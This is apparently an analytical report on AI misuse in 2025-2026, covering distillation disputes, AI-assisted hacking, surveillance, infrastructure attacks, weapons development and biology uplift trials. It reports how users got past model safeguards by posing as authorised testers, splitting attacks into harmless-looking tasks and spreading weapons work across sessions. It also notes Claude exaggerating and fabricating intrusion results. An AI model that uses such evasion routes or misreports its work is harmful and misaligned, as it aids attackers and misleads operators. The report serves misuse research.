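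The arrangement also exposed the users. The Russian operator's requests contained working log-in details for a government database, and DeepSeek passed them to a company in the United States. Armies and ministries that learn of this may stop trusting commercial services and run open-weight models on their own machines instead.

### The American advisory and the replies

Two days before Anthropic's report, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.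 They consider DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of data obtained this way.

The advisory lists which models each company copied but doesn't publish the underlying evidence, and one list contains an error. According to that list, DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, but the dates would still be wrong. The error doesn't disprove the general accusation, which Anthropic's records support for five of the six companies, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for details.

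China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusation was baseless. In a statement translated in The National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use, said American companies extensively distil Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately comment, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

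The charge of double standards has some force. Elon Musk has said that his company distilled OpenAI's models while developing Grok. Music publishers are suing Anthropic, accusing it of copying song lyrics to train Claude, which Anthropic defends as fair use. However, learning from a model whose owner has published it is different from opening thousands of accounts with stolen cards. The ministry's statement did not address the false accounts. In talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had told their American counterparts that they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment.

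### How much a copy gains

An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

A direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the copied answers. According to CNAS, no outsider has done this for a leading Chinese model because it would require the company's unfinished model, its private data and the copied material, and then training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

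Smaller experiments show that distillation can have a large effect. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek reported that a 32-billion-weight Qwen model solved 47% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition when trained by reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6% when trained on answers written by R1. DeepSeek owned R1, so this was ordinary distillation, and the student was far smaller than today's leading models. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the frontier would probably still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI measurements cited by CNAS also showed meaningful gains on particular tests.

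In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published on Interconnects, Lambert argues that a laboratory can improve enormously from distillation in a skill for which it has no training system of its own, but gain much less elsewhere. His later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, describes training on copied answers as only the start of a long process that includes extensive reinforcement learning. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that frontier models' answers are useful early in training but doubts that Chinese laboratories would suffer much without them.

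CNAS argues that well-run companies in a fierce market would not use distillation if it weren't worthwhile. But heavily discounted accounts are so cheap compared with training a model that even a modest gain would justify the trouble. CNAS is more persuasive about using the teacher model as a grader. If copiers use American models to guide reinforcement learning, the growing importance of that stage doesn't necessarily make distillation less useful. Chinese companies also have a strong incentive to save money. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

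The argument was sharpest over Kimi K3, which Moonshot introduced on 16 July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Claude Fable, and the September advisory repeated the claim. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that K3 learned from text written by Claude, but it doesn't show which Claude model wrote the text or whether Moonshot collected it deliberately.

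The dates make Fable an unlikely explanation. According to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, told TechCrunch that Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July, which left about two weeks to generate the data, train a model and release it. Lambert also thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3. The only attempt to copy Fable that Anthropic describes in its September report was Z.ai's. Earlier Claude models are more plausible teachers, since in February Anthropic had accused Moonshot of copying them.

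聯合新聞網's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術* reports that a Moonshot executive, Huang Zhenxin, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited three of the company's own techniques. He said one of them achieves with 20 trillion tokens of training data what other methods achieve with 40 trillion. The techniques could account for much of K3's efficiency, but a company can invent better methods and still train on a rival's answers. Even Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and criticizes open models, accepted that distillation could not explain K3's performance, according to 李 (2026) in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*.

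A student can also overtake its teacher in some skills, because its developer keeps training it. In April the White House said that covertly distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking ability of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model.

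Distillation probably saves Chinese companies time and computing power, possibly a great deal of both in skills where they are weak. The evidence doesn't show that it is the main reason for their progress. If it isn't, stopping distillation would delay the next open-weight model by less than the US government hopes.

### Where the copies end up

According to Anthropic, before GLM-5.3 was released, Z.ai collected another American developer's answers to hacking problems and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade them. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August. Nobody outside Z.ai knows how much of the model's skill came from those answers, but whatever it learned from a closed model is now available to anyone. Other developers can distil GLM-5.3 without using false accounts, then publish their own models.

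The American developer has a chance to interrupt this only while the copier is still querying its model, and Z.ai's chance ended when it published the weights. If a criminal group then ran GLM-5.3 on a hijacked server, the American developer would have no reason to suspect that its model's answers had helped.

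## Cyberattack, espionage and influence operations

Breaking into a ministry's network takes several kinds of work, which used to require different specialists. Someone has to find out which of the ministry's computers face the internet, write software that gets past its defences, and search an unfamiliar network for files worth stealing. If they steal a lot of files, analysts then have to read them, often in a foreign language. An intelligence service has staff for all of this. AI models now do much of the work that a gang of three would otherwise have had to hire people for.

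### What AI speeds up and what people still do

| Stage | Work that AI speeds up | Work that people mostly keep |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Gathering public information about organisations and their staff | Deciding whom to attack, and why |
| Reconnaissance | Mapping the exposed systems of many organisations at once | Setting the limits of the search |
| Preparing tools | Writing, testing and repairing malicious software | Deciding what the tools should do |
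| Getting in | Writing deceptive messages and trying out weaknesses | Approving the step from looking to breaking in |
| Moving through the network | Working out how the network fits together and what each stolen log-in opens | Approving access to the most sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Copying, translating and sorting files | Choosing what to take and keep |
| Using the results | Summarising them | Demanding a ransom, selling the data or acting on the intelligence |

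Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives an example in which Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a flaw in a target's systems, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. Copying and sorting a database took the model two to six hours and the operator five to 20 minutes. At those rates, one person could run about two dozen intrusions at once, although checking the model's mistakes would take up some of the operator's time. In some later operations, models worked for hours or days with hardly any supervision.

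### Anthropic's September 2026 report

Much of the public evidence about hackers' use of AI comes from developers, who can examine what banned users did on their services. Anthropic's September 2026 report, the source of the distillation figures for Alibaba and Moonshot, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It deals with cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Apart from one distillation case, all the misuse involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the stronger Fable and Mythos.

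Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases it had found and acknowledges that they aren't typical, so they can't show how common such misuse is. They also can't show what the attackers would have achieved without Claude. Anthropic tries to judge how much Claude helped by looking at the speed, scale and depth of each operation, but it has no matching group of attackers who worked without AI.

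Anthropic also does not see what people do with other developers' models. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said that some users had moved to open models when Anthropic's safeguards and bans became too much trouble, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*. If Anthropic finds fewer cases next year, that might only mean attackers have switched to other models.

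Anthropic sells AI, so it has reasons to present its models as powerful and its investigators as alert. But it also reported failures of its own safeguards. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused a request but complied when the user tried again, and in another it complied over many sessions.

The cases better support the narrower claim that some very small groups have run large campaigns. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. The activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, combined them with data from older thefts, and built a search engine that let anyone look up members of a political movement by name. In China, a group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations and had Claude search around the clock for unknown flaws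 in security products. One of its automated searches found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters stole more than 2,100 log-in tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

Another criminal group attacked roughly 30 AI companies in four days in the hope of reaching an unreleased Claude model, and failed.

The cases don't fully support the claim in CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* that AI has removed the skill advantage that set state hackers apart from lone criminals. The activist broke into political parties and media sites, which are usually easier targets than an intelligence agency. A state also has people who can use what it steals, and a subscription to an AI model doesn't provide them.

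### The Russian-linked campaign

The most extensive espionage case in the report involves at least one Russian-speaking operator. Anthropic says its findings fit public reporting that links the activity to Midnight Blizzard, a group Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies.

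They took hundreds of gigabytes of data. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. Over several days, they worked out the product's design, parts and suppliers, as well as details of an unannounced product. They also obtained email records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military college, and tried to copy the private messages of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. They took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a North African government's technology authority.

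The hackers used AI at every stage. Their AI agents watched for signs that security products were detecting the group's malware, and rewrote it until it went undetected again. Detection used to force spies to spend time building new tools. Anthropic thinks capable attackers could now, at least in theory, rebuild their tools faster than defenders can learn to detect them. A person still chose the targets and refined the agents' instructions.

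Part of this account has outside support. To reach guests connected with Ukraine, the group broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, a method Microsoft had described in July 2026. How much Claude helped is much harder to establish. In 2020, before anyone had models like these, Midnight Blizzard got into several American government departments through the software supplier SolarWinds. If Anthropic has identified the group correctly, it was already among the best in the world and might have stolen much of the same material without Claude by using more people or taking longer.

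### The November 2025 campaign and its critics

Anthropic had disclosed an earlier espionage campaign on 13 November 2025, about two months after detecting it. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were carrying out authorised tests. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

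Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Automation let the attackers make many more attempts, but most failed, and Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported log-ins that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check everything.

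Outside researchers objected that they could verify little of this. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, they complained that Anthropic had published none of the usual technical traces, such as internet addresses or file signatures, that would let other organisations check their networks for the same intruders. SC Media noted that Anthropic hadn't explained how it identified the group as Chinese and that no government had publicly confirmed it. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that some experts thought the company had played down the human role. Their criticism is reasonable, because the percentage of the work done by a model is a poor measure of its importance. For example, an operator may contribute more in ten minutes of choosing the right target than a model does in four hours of scanning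 it.

Yann LeCun repeated his earlier charge of self-interest, saying that Anthropic was frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. The charge fits the facts badly, since the attackers had used a closed model.

The lack of technical traces was the most serious of these faults, and Anthropic has partly corrected it by publishing traces for several hacking cases in its 2026 report. The security firm Volexity had also found independent evidence of the general trend. A month before the disclosure, it concluded with high confidence that another group, believed to be linked to China, was using language models. It based this on the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and on some nonsensical decisions that a person would be unlikely to make. Anthropic is still the only source for how far the November campaign ran by itself.

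### The study of 832 banned accounts

The cases in a broader sample are less dramatic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and sorted 13,873 recorded actions using a standard catalogue of attack methods. About 67% of the users had Claude help write malicious software, and 84% used it to avoid detection. Only 54 users, or 6.5%, used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

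Most of these people used AI to write code while preparing an attack, and few used it to carry one out. The long automated operations in the September report are extreme cases. Even the 832 accounts were not a random sample, because Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify.

The study also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, which added together the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though the study acknowledges that better detection may explain some of the rise. The score measures how worrying a case is rather than whether an attack would succeed. Users' technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of their score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

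Guru and colleagues think the software that the most dangerous users build around a model will increasingly set them apart. This software lets the model carry out successive stages of an attack without waiting for instructions. The Chinese group of November 2025 built its own, but others can now download something similar. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) reports that the security company Recorded Future found nearly 3,000 servers running ARTEX, twice as many as a month earlier. ARTEX is a free agent that carries out break-ins largely by itself. The count doesn't show how many of the servers belong to criminals, since companies also use such agents to test their defences.

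### Influence operations and surveillance

An influence operation tries to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Anthropic describes nine such operations and rates their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from category one (material confined to a single community on one platform) to category six.

A French advertising agency, LKM Company, used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. More than 250 fake accounts commented on the articles. AI made the articles almost free to write, but hardly any real people responded, and Anthropic put the operation in category two. Anthropic stopped some operations early, however, and those might have found an audience if they had continued.

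The influence operations that reached real audiences already had a way to reach them. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic supplied daily material to a radio station in the capital. Anthropic placed it in category four, a rating based only on how far the material spread. Nobody knows whether the material changed listeners' opinions.

Surveillance of dissidents, unlike an influence operation, doesn't need an audience. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked units that it associates with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit, which claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. What then happened to the people behind those accounts is unknown. In a separate Chinese operation, a state security office asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver,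 so surveillance is also a concern in countries where exiles have settled.

Klein told Axios that AI makes such spying cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Lower costs can still lead governments to monitor more people, because an exile too obscure to justify an analyst's time may be worth a few cents of computing. Banning a user may also come too late to stop the surveillance. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models and kept working after Anthropic closed the account.

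### Infrastructure

The use of AI for theft, spying and extortion is well documented. Many officials fear the more serious harm of a lasting loss of electricity, water or banking, but there is no public evidence that attackers have yet used AI to cause one.

The best-documented attempt took place in Mexico between December 2025 and February 2026. An unknown attacker broke into the networks of several government organisations, including the office network of a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment, but Claude, which the attacker was using to survey the office network, identified a server connected to the waterworks' monitoring and control systems as a valuable target. Claude then tried many passwords,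 but none worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the equipment.

According to *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine that the attacker had also used one of its models to analyse and summarise stolen material. OpenAI said it had banned the accounts.

The methods were ordinary, and Dragos had not seen AI disrupt industrial systems by itself in any real attack. But Claude supplied knowledge the attacker lacked, which is worrying. Few hackers understand the specialised equipment that runs waterworks and factories, and this used to give these sites some protection.

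In August 2026 the NSA (2026) and other American agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens industrial controllers in the United States. These controllers are small computers that run machinery such as pumps and valves. The agencies called the threat active, but the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance, preparation and testing rather than confirmed destruction.

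Attacks in October caused physical damage, though AI's part in them is unproved. On the night of the 11th, hackers turned up the temperature in refrigerators at about 700 shops and other businesses in France, which ruined food and started at least 15 fires. They also hit several small hydroelectric plants, with "moderate effects", according to Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026). France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. In November similar attacks struck supermarkets in ten other European countries, according to The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026). Iran denies any role.

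There are hints that AI helped the attackers. According to ynet, an Israeli specialist told NPR that he thought AI had let them quickly learn how to disrupt industrial refrigeration. The Israeli security firm Claroty used AI to reproduce about six months of its own research on such systems in 28 minutes, although repeating a known result is easier than finding it the first time. Recorded Future found that a group that is probably part of Shahid Kaveh now runs AI tools on its own servers, but IntelFusions notes that the researchers have not linked those servers to the French attacks.

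The attackers may not have needed help. Security experts thought the sabotage looked easy, and the company behind many of the refrigerators said several were obsolete or ran outdated software, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*.

Causing a long blackout is much harder than spoiling food. When Russian hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating the switches by hand. To keep the power off, an attacker has to damage equipment that takes months to replace, or keep breaking in faster than the engineers can recover. TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking* mentions a British power plant that went offline for several days in August 2026 after a cyberattack blamed on Iran. That is closer to a long blackout, but no role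 for AI is publicly known.

American officials told Congress in November that recent outages at banks and in air travel came from maintenance and technical changes rather than cyberattacks, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems*.

Laboratory tests suggest that models are good at planning attacks on infrastructure. The security company Frenos, which sells protection against such attacks, asked ten models for plans to attack simulated water and power systems. The three best models produced workable plans about 90% of the time, and the best open-weight model did so 36% of the time, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. But the models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they didn't have, and Frenos had given them information that a real attacker would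 first need to find.

### Whether defenders gain as much

Anthropic says it keeps releasing models that hackers can use because defenders need the same abilities. Its investigators used Claude to analyze the data from the November 2025 campaign. Defenders also have some advantages over intruders. A software company can search its own source code before release, while an intruder often has to work from the outside, and one repair can protect every customer who installs it. Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start as well, though probably of only a few months.

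This argument is strongest for software whose makers and users keep it up to date, but much of the equipment that keeps a country running is old and has few people to look after it. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency reported that over 70% of those it had recently inspected were breaking basic security rules, for example by keeping factory passwords (Hammer, *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*). An AI model that finds more flaws in these utilities' controllers does them little good if nobody is there to install the repairs.

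Mistakes also tend to hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker can let a model fail a hundred times and lose only a little money, provided nobody notices. A power company that lets a model change settings on live equipment could cause the outage it was trying to prevent, so it has to keep people involved and work more slowly. ShinyHunters' affiliates once went from a single stolen log-in token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, which leaves a security team little time to respond, especially overnight.

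But the attackers in these cases mostly relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen log-ins, missing updates and exposed equipment. Fixing these weaknesses works against both human and AI attackers. Dragos recommends fixing them first, then monitoring activity inside industrial networks, since some intruders will still get in. A large bank can do both, and can use AI to monitor its network overnight. A small town's waterworks probably can't, and would gain more from disconnecting its controllers from the public internet.

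## Weapons programmes, conventional and biological

Unlike a cyberattack, an attack with a rocket or a virus requires someone to build the rocket or grow the virus first. AI can do much of the desk work for a guided rocket, such as writing steering software, simulating flights and drafting funding proposals. People still have to build a motor that burns evenly, make parts that survive the launch and carry out enough test firings to learn why the early rockets missed. In a biological programme, a model can similarly summarise papers, plan experiments and analyse results, but people have to obtain the organisms, keep cultures alive and notice when something at the bench has gone wrong.

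The desk work also includes weapons proposals and intelligence reports. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes a user, probably associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer, who had Claude draft a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. After each draft, the user told Claude to play a hostile expert reviewer, then used the criticism to improve the next draft. Another user in China, who led a team of three writing defence intelligence, had Claude compile a 23-page report on a foreign military's microwave weapons.

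AI can even give some help with obtaining materials. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries for European-made goods with military uses, write to suppliers and handle the paperwork for tenders of roughly 40 items each. In briefings to a superior, the user openly described this as a way around European trade controls. Anthropic does not report whether any of the goods reached Russia. Finding a willing seller is part of obtaining a component, but the seller must also have it and the shipment must get past customs undetected.

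### The Yemeni workshop

Only one of the six conventional weapons cases in the report, the one in Yemen, reached a live firing. The group worked in northern Yemen on a guided rocket, a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider, and a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, roughly the distance to Tel Aviv. Anthropic identifies the users only by location, but The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, calls them Houthis.

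They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, instead of hiring software engineers. One copy of Claude wrote code, a second did research and a third reviewed the first copy's code. Claude wrote and tuned software that steers and steadies a rocket in flight, and tested it in simulated flights. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but others got through because the users hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions, so that no single session revealed the whole project.

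The group then fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, since within hours the users asked Claude to work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. It banned the accounts, passed information to governments and companies, and has since introduced filters for weapons development and powerful explosives. But the group had already built its offline simulation toolkit, which runs without Claude or commercial engineering software.

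With the toolkit, the group can test a change to its software without using up a rocket. The usefulness of such a test depends on how closely the simulation matches a real flight, and the failed test suggests that the group had misunderstood something. The toolkit doesn't write new code, although an open-weight model could. David Reis of Alice, a company that sells protection against AI misuse, told The National that investigators lose track of such work once it goes offline. Outsiders might not find out whether a second rocket flew better.

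The Houthis have fired ballistic missiles at Israel since 2023, so the long-range missile would not have extended their reach. United Nations investigators have traced much of their missile technology to Iran. A missile of their own design would mainly have made them less dependent on Iran, which matters if Iran ever wants them to stop firing. The guided rocket was a more modest project and probably closer to success, since it had already reached testing, though the test failed.

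### A Russian drone swarm and a list of targets in Taiwan

In mid-May 2026 a small team in Russia began using Claude to build software for a swarm of explosive drones. The drones were meant to share information, identify targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team trained its recognition software on combat footage from Ukraine and repeatedly used a point in the Donetsk region as its demonstration target. Anthropic believes the team members were freelancers with ties to a regional university and were not working as a state body. They claimed funding from the Russian defence ministry and other sources, but Anthropic could not confirm this.

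The team ran the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic reports no flights. A swarm that works on a bench may fail in the air in strong wind or when an opponent jams its radio links. To fix those failures, the team would have needed many drones and probably many crashes.

The Chinese case concerns planning rather than a weapon. A defence researcher with links to the army's Academy of Military Sciences used Claude to build a program of about 16 modules and took it through 12 versions. Some of the academy's institutes had also worked on ChatBIT. The program estimates what an opponent's radars and air-defence missiles can detect, ranks them as targets and assigns jamming missions against them over a campaign of several days. Partway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker,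 an early-warning radar, major air bases and batteries of Patriot missiles.

The planning program was the most complete of the three products because it didn't need a factory. Its value in a war would depend on how accurately it describes real radars, and Anthropic reports no sign that Chinese forces have used it. The choice of scenario is weak evidence of a plan to attack, since armies rehearse against their most likely opponent. The case does show that a researcher with military links chose a commercial American model for the job. The researcher had also connected the program to a second model on an internal network, so the ban may not have hindered the project much.

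### Anthropic's tests of targeting and weapons software

The cases show what people tried to do. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports controlled tests of the capabilities of the Claude models and some open-weight models, including Kimi K3.

One group of tests imitates an intelligence analyst's work of identifying and locating people. For 200 tasks, the testers generated social media accounts for two fictional protest movements and asked models to match accounts that belonged to the same person. Mythos Preview did best, and Kimi K3 did about as well as the leading models except on the hard tasks. A person would need about two and a half hours just to read a typical file of 37,000 words, while Mythos Preview delivered its full assessment in about 11 minutes.

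The models also had to work out where people had taken 6,000 photographs, without searching the web. The best human players of GeoGuessr, a game that involves the same skill, miss by a median of 151 kilometres, although they can look around in the street scenes they are shown. In another test, models read a week of posts by each of 1,697 anonymised Twitter users and estimated where they lived. At least one model placed 135 of them, or 8%, within a kilometre of home. Most of the 135 had named a street, a venue or a university building.

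The weapons tests used a small simulated drone. A model wrote the drone's flight software and revised it using the results of each launch. Each trial had 12 launches, or 15 when the drone had to drop a load.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a photograph (median error) | 37 km | 47 km | 181 km | 384 km | 385 km |
| Locating a writer's home (median error) | 20 km | 21 km | 22 km | 31 km | 26 km |
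| Hitting a parked, brightly coloured car | 70% | 53% | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Hitting the car at road speed | 20% | 17% | 47% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Dropping a load within 5 m of a still target | 92% | Nearly all | Nearly all | 92% | 83% |
| Dropping a load within 5 m of a moving target | 77% | 69% | 76% | Under half | 53% |

Success rates fell quickly as conditions became more like a battlefield. No model could reliably hit a car that was camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys. In gusting wind, Opus 5 dropped its load close to a weaving target on 28% of flights, and the next best model did so on 7%. When the testers cut off satellite navigation, Opus 5 still arrived within five metres on about a third of flights, while Kimi K3 ended up more than 100 metres away. This is a serious weakness because both armies in Ukraine jam satellite signals heavily.

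Anthropic regards the results as a lower bound, because the models worked alone and without the internet, whereas a real group would have people to catch mistakes and could look things up. That is fair, but the simulation was also easier than reality in some respects, with simple graphics and no hardware to break. Anthropic did not compare people working with and without AI, so the tests do not measure how much the models would help a group. Some Ukrainian drones already fly the last few hundred metres by themselves, so a state at war would gain little from software that hits a parked car 15% of the time, but a group with no engineers might find it useful.

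Kimi K3, which anyone can download, was close to the best models at locating people from what they wrote, though it was far behind them at hitting cars.

### Novices in the laboratory

Researchers have measured uplift more directly in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks resembling the steps needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. Half could use the leading models of the time, with safety filters switched off, and the rest had only the internet.

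The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). At growing cells, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, though the difference could plausibly be due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

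A null result from so few successes is weak evidence that AI made no difference. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success on the core tasks. People with AI also got further at nearly every intermediate step, and a longer trial might have turned some of that progress into completed tasks. The result does count against a very large effect in mid-2025. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others to finish.

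The participants' accounts suggest why the models helped so little. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument, which is hard to convey in text. The models also often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks, and a beginner had no way to tell. Hong and colleagues point out that their participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stocked inventory, so the trial left out the work of setting up a laboratory and acquiring supplies.

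The gain was much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little biological training on eight sets of written and programming problems, some for as long as 13 hours. Accuracy rose more than threefold with AI, from about 5% to a little over 17%. The paper's headline figure, 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, though the experts had no AI and at most half an hour per question.

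The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were getting less out of the models than they could have. AI made no clear difference on the one problem set where everybody received the key scientific paper in advance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper turned a literature search into a reading exercise. If so, much of a model's benefit to novices comes from helping them find the right source quickly. About 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards.

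High scores on written questions had caused much of the original alarm. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, as one of the laboratory trial's organisers recalls in a post for METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation. Open-weight models now do well on such tests too. Kimi K3 scored 59.3% on a test of routine laboratory knowledge where 33% is enough to beat the median expert, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). However, rescuing a failed experiment is still much harder than answering a question about one.

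### Trained biologists

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that how much AI helps depends on what the user already knows, and that experts in neighbouring subjects may use it to bridge gaps between disciplines. These experts can recognise a bad answer and have some of the practical skill that novices lack.

For its April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons, 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, each enough to ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for the ten who used the older Opus 4.6. They also did significantly better than six people with only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best still had two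 critical failures. The ranking of models is uncertain, because an earlier group using Opus 4.5, a still older model, averaged 5.6, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. That earlier group had an extra day to complete its 16 hours of work, and all the groups were small.

Even with a perfect protocol, much work would have remained, because the procedure is difficult even for experts. Most members of a separate panel of more than a dozen specialists found that the model saved them meaningful time. The panel also thought it was overconfident and proposed overly complicated solutions, and one member said some of its suggestions would have guaranteed failure.

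Mythos 5, which Anthropic assessed that June, gave more cause for concern. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with specialists in plant disease. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The exercise was small, defensive and done on paper. No team worked without the model, so the time saved is only the graders' estimate. Still, the result suggests that AI can make up for missing specialist knowledge when the user is already a trained scientist.

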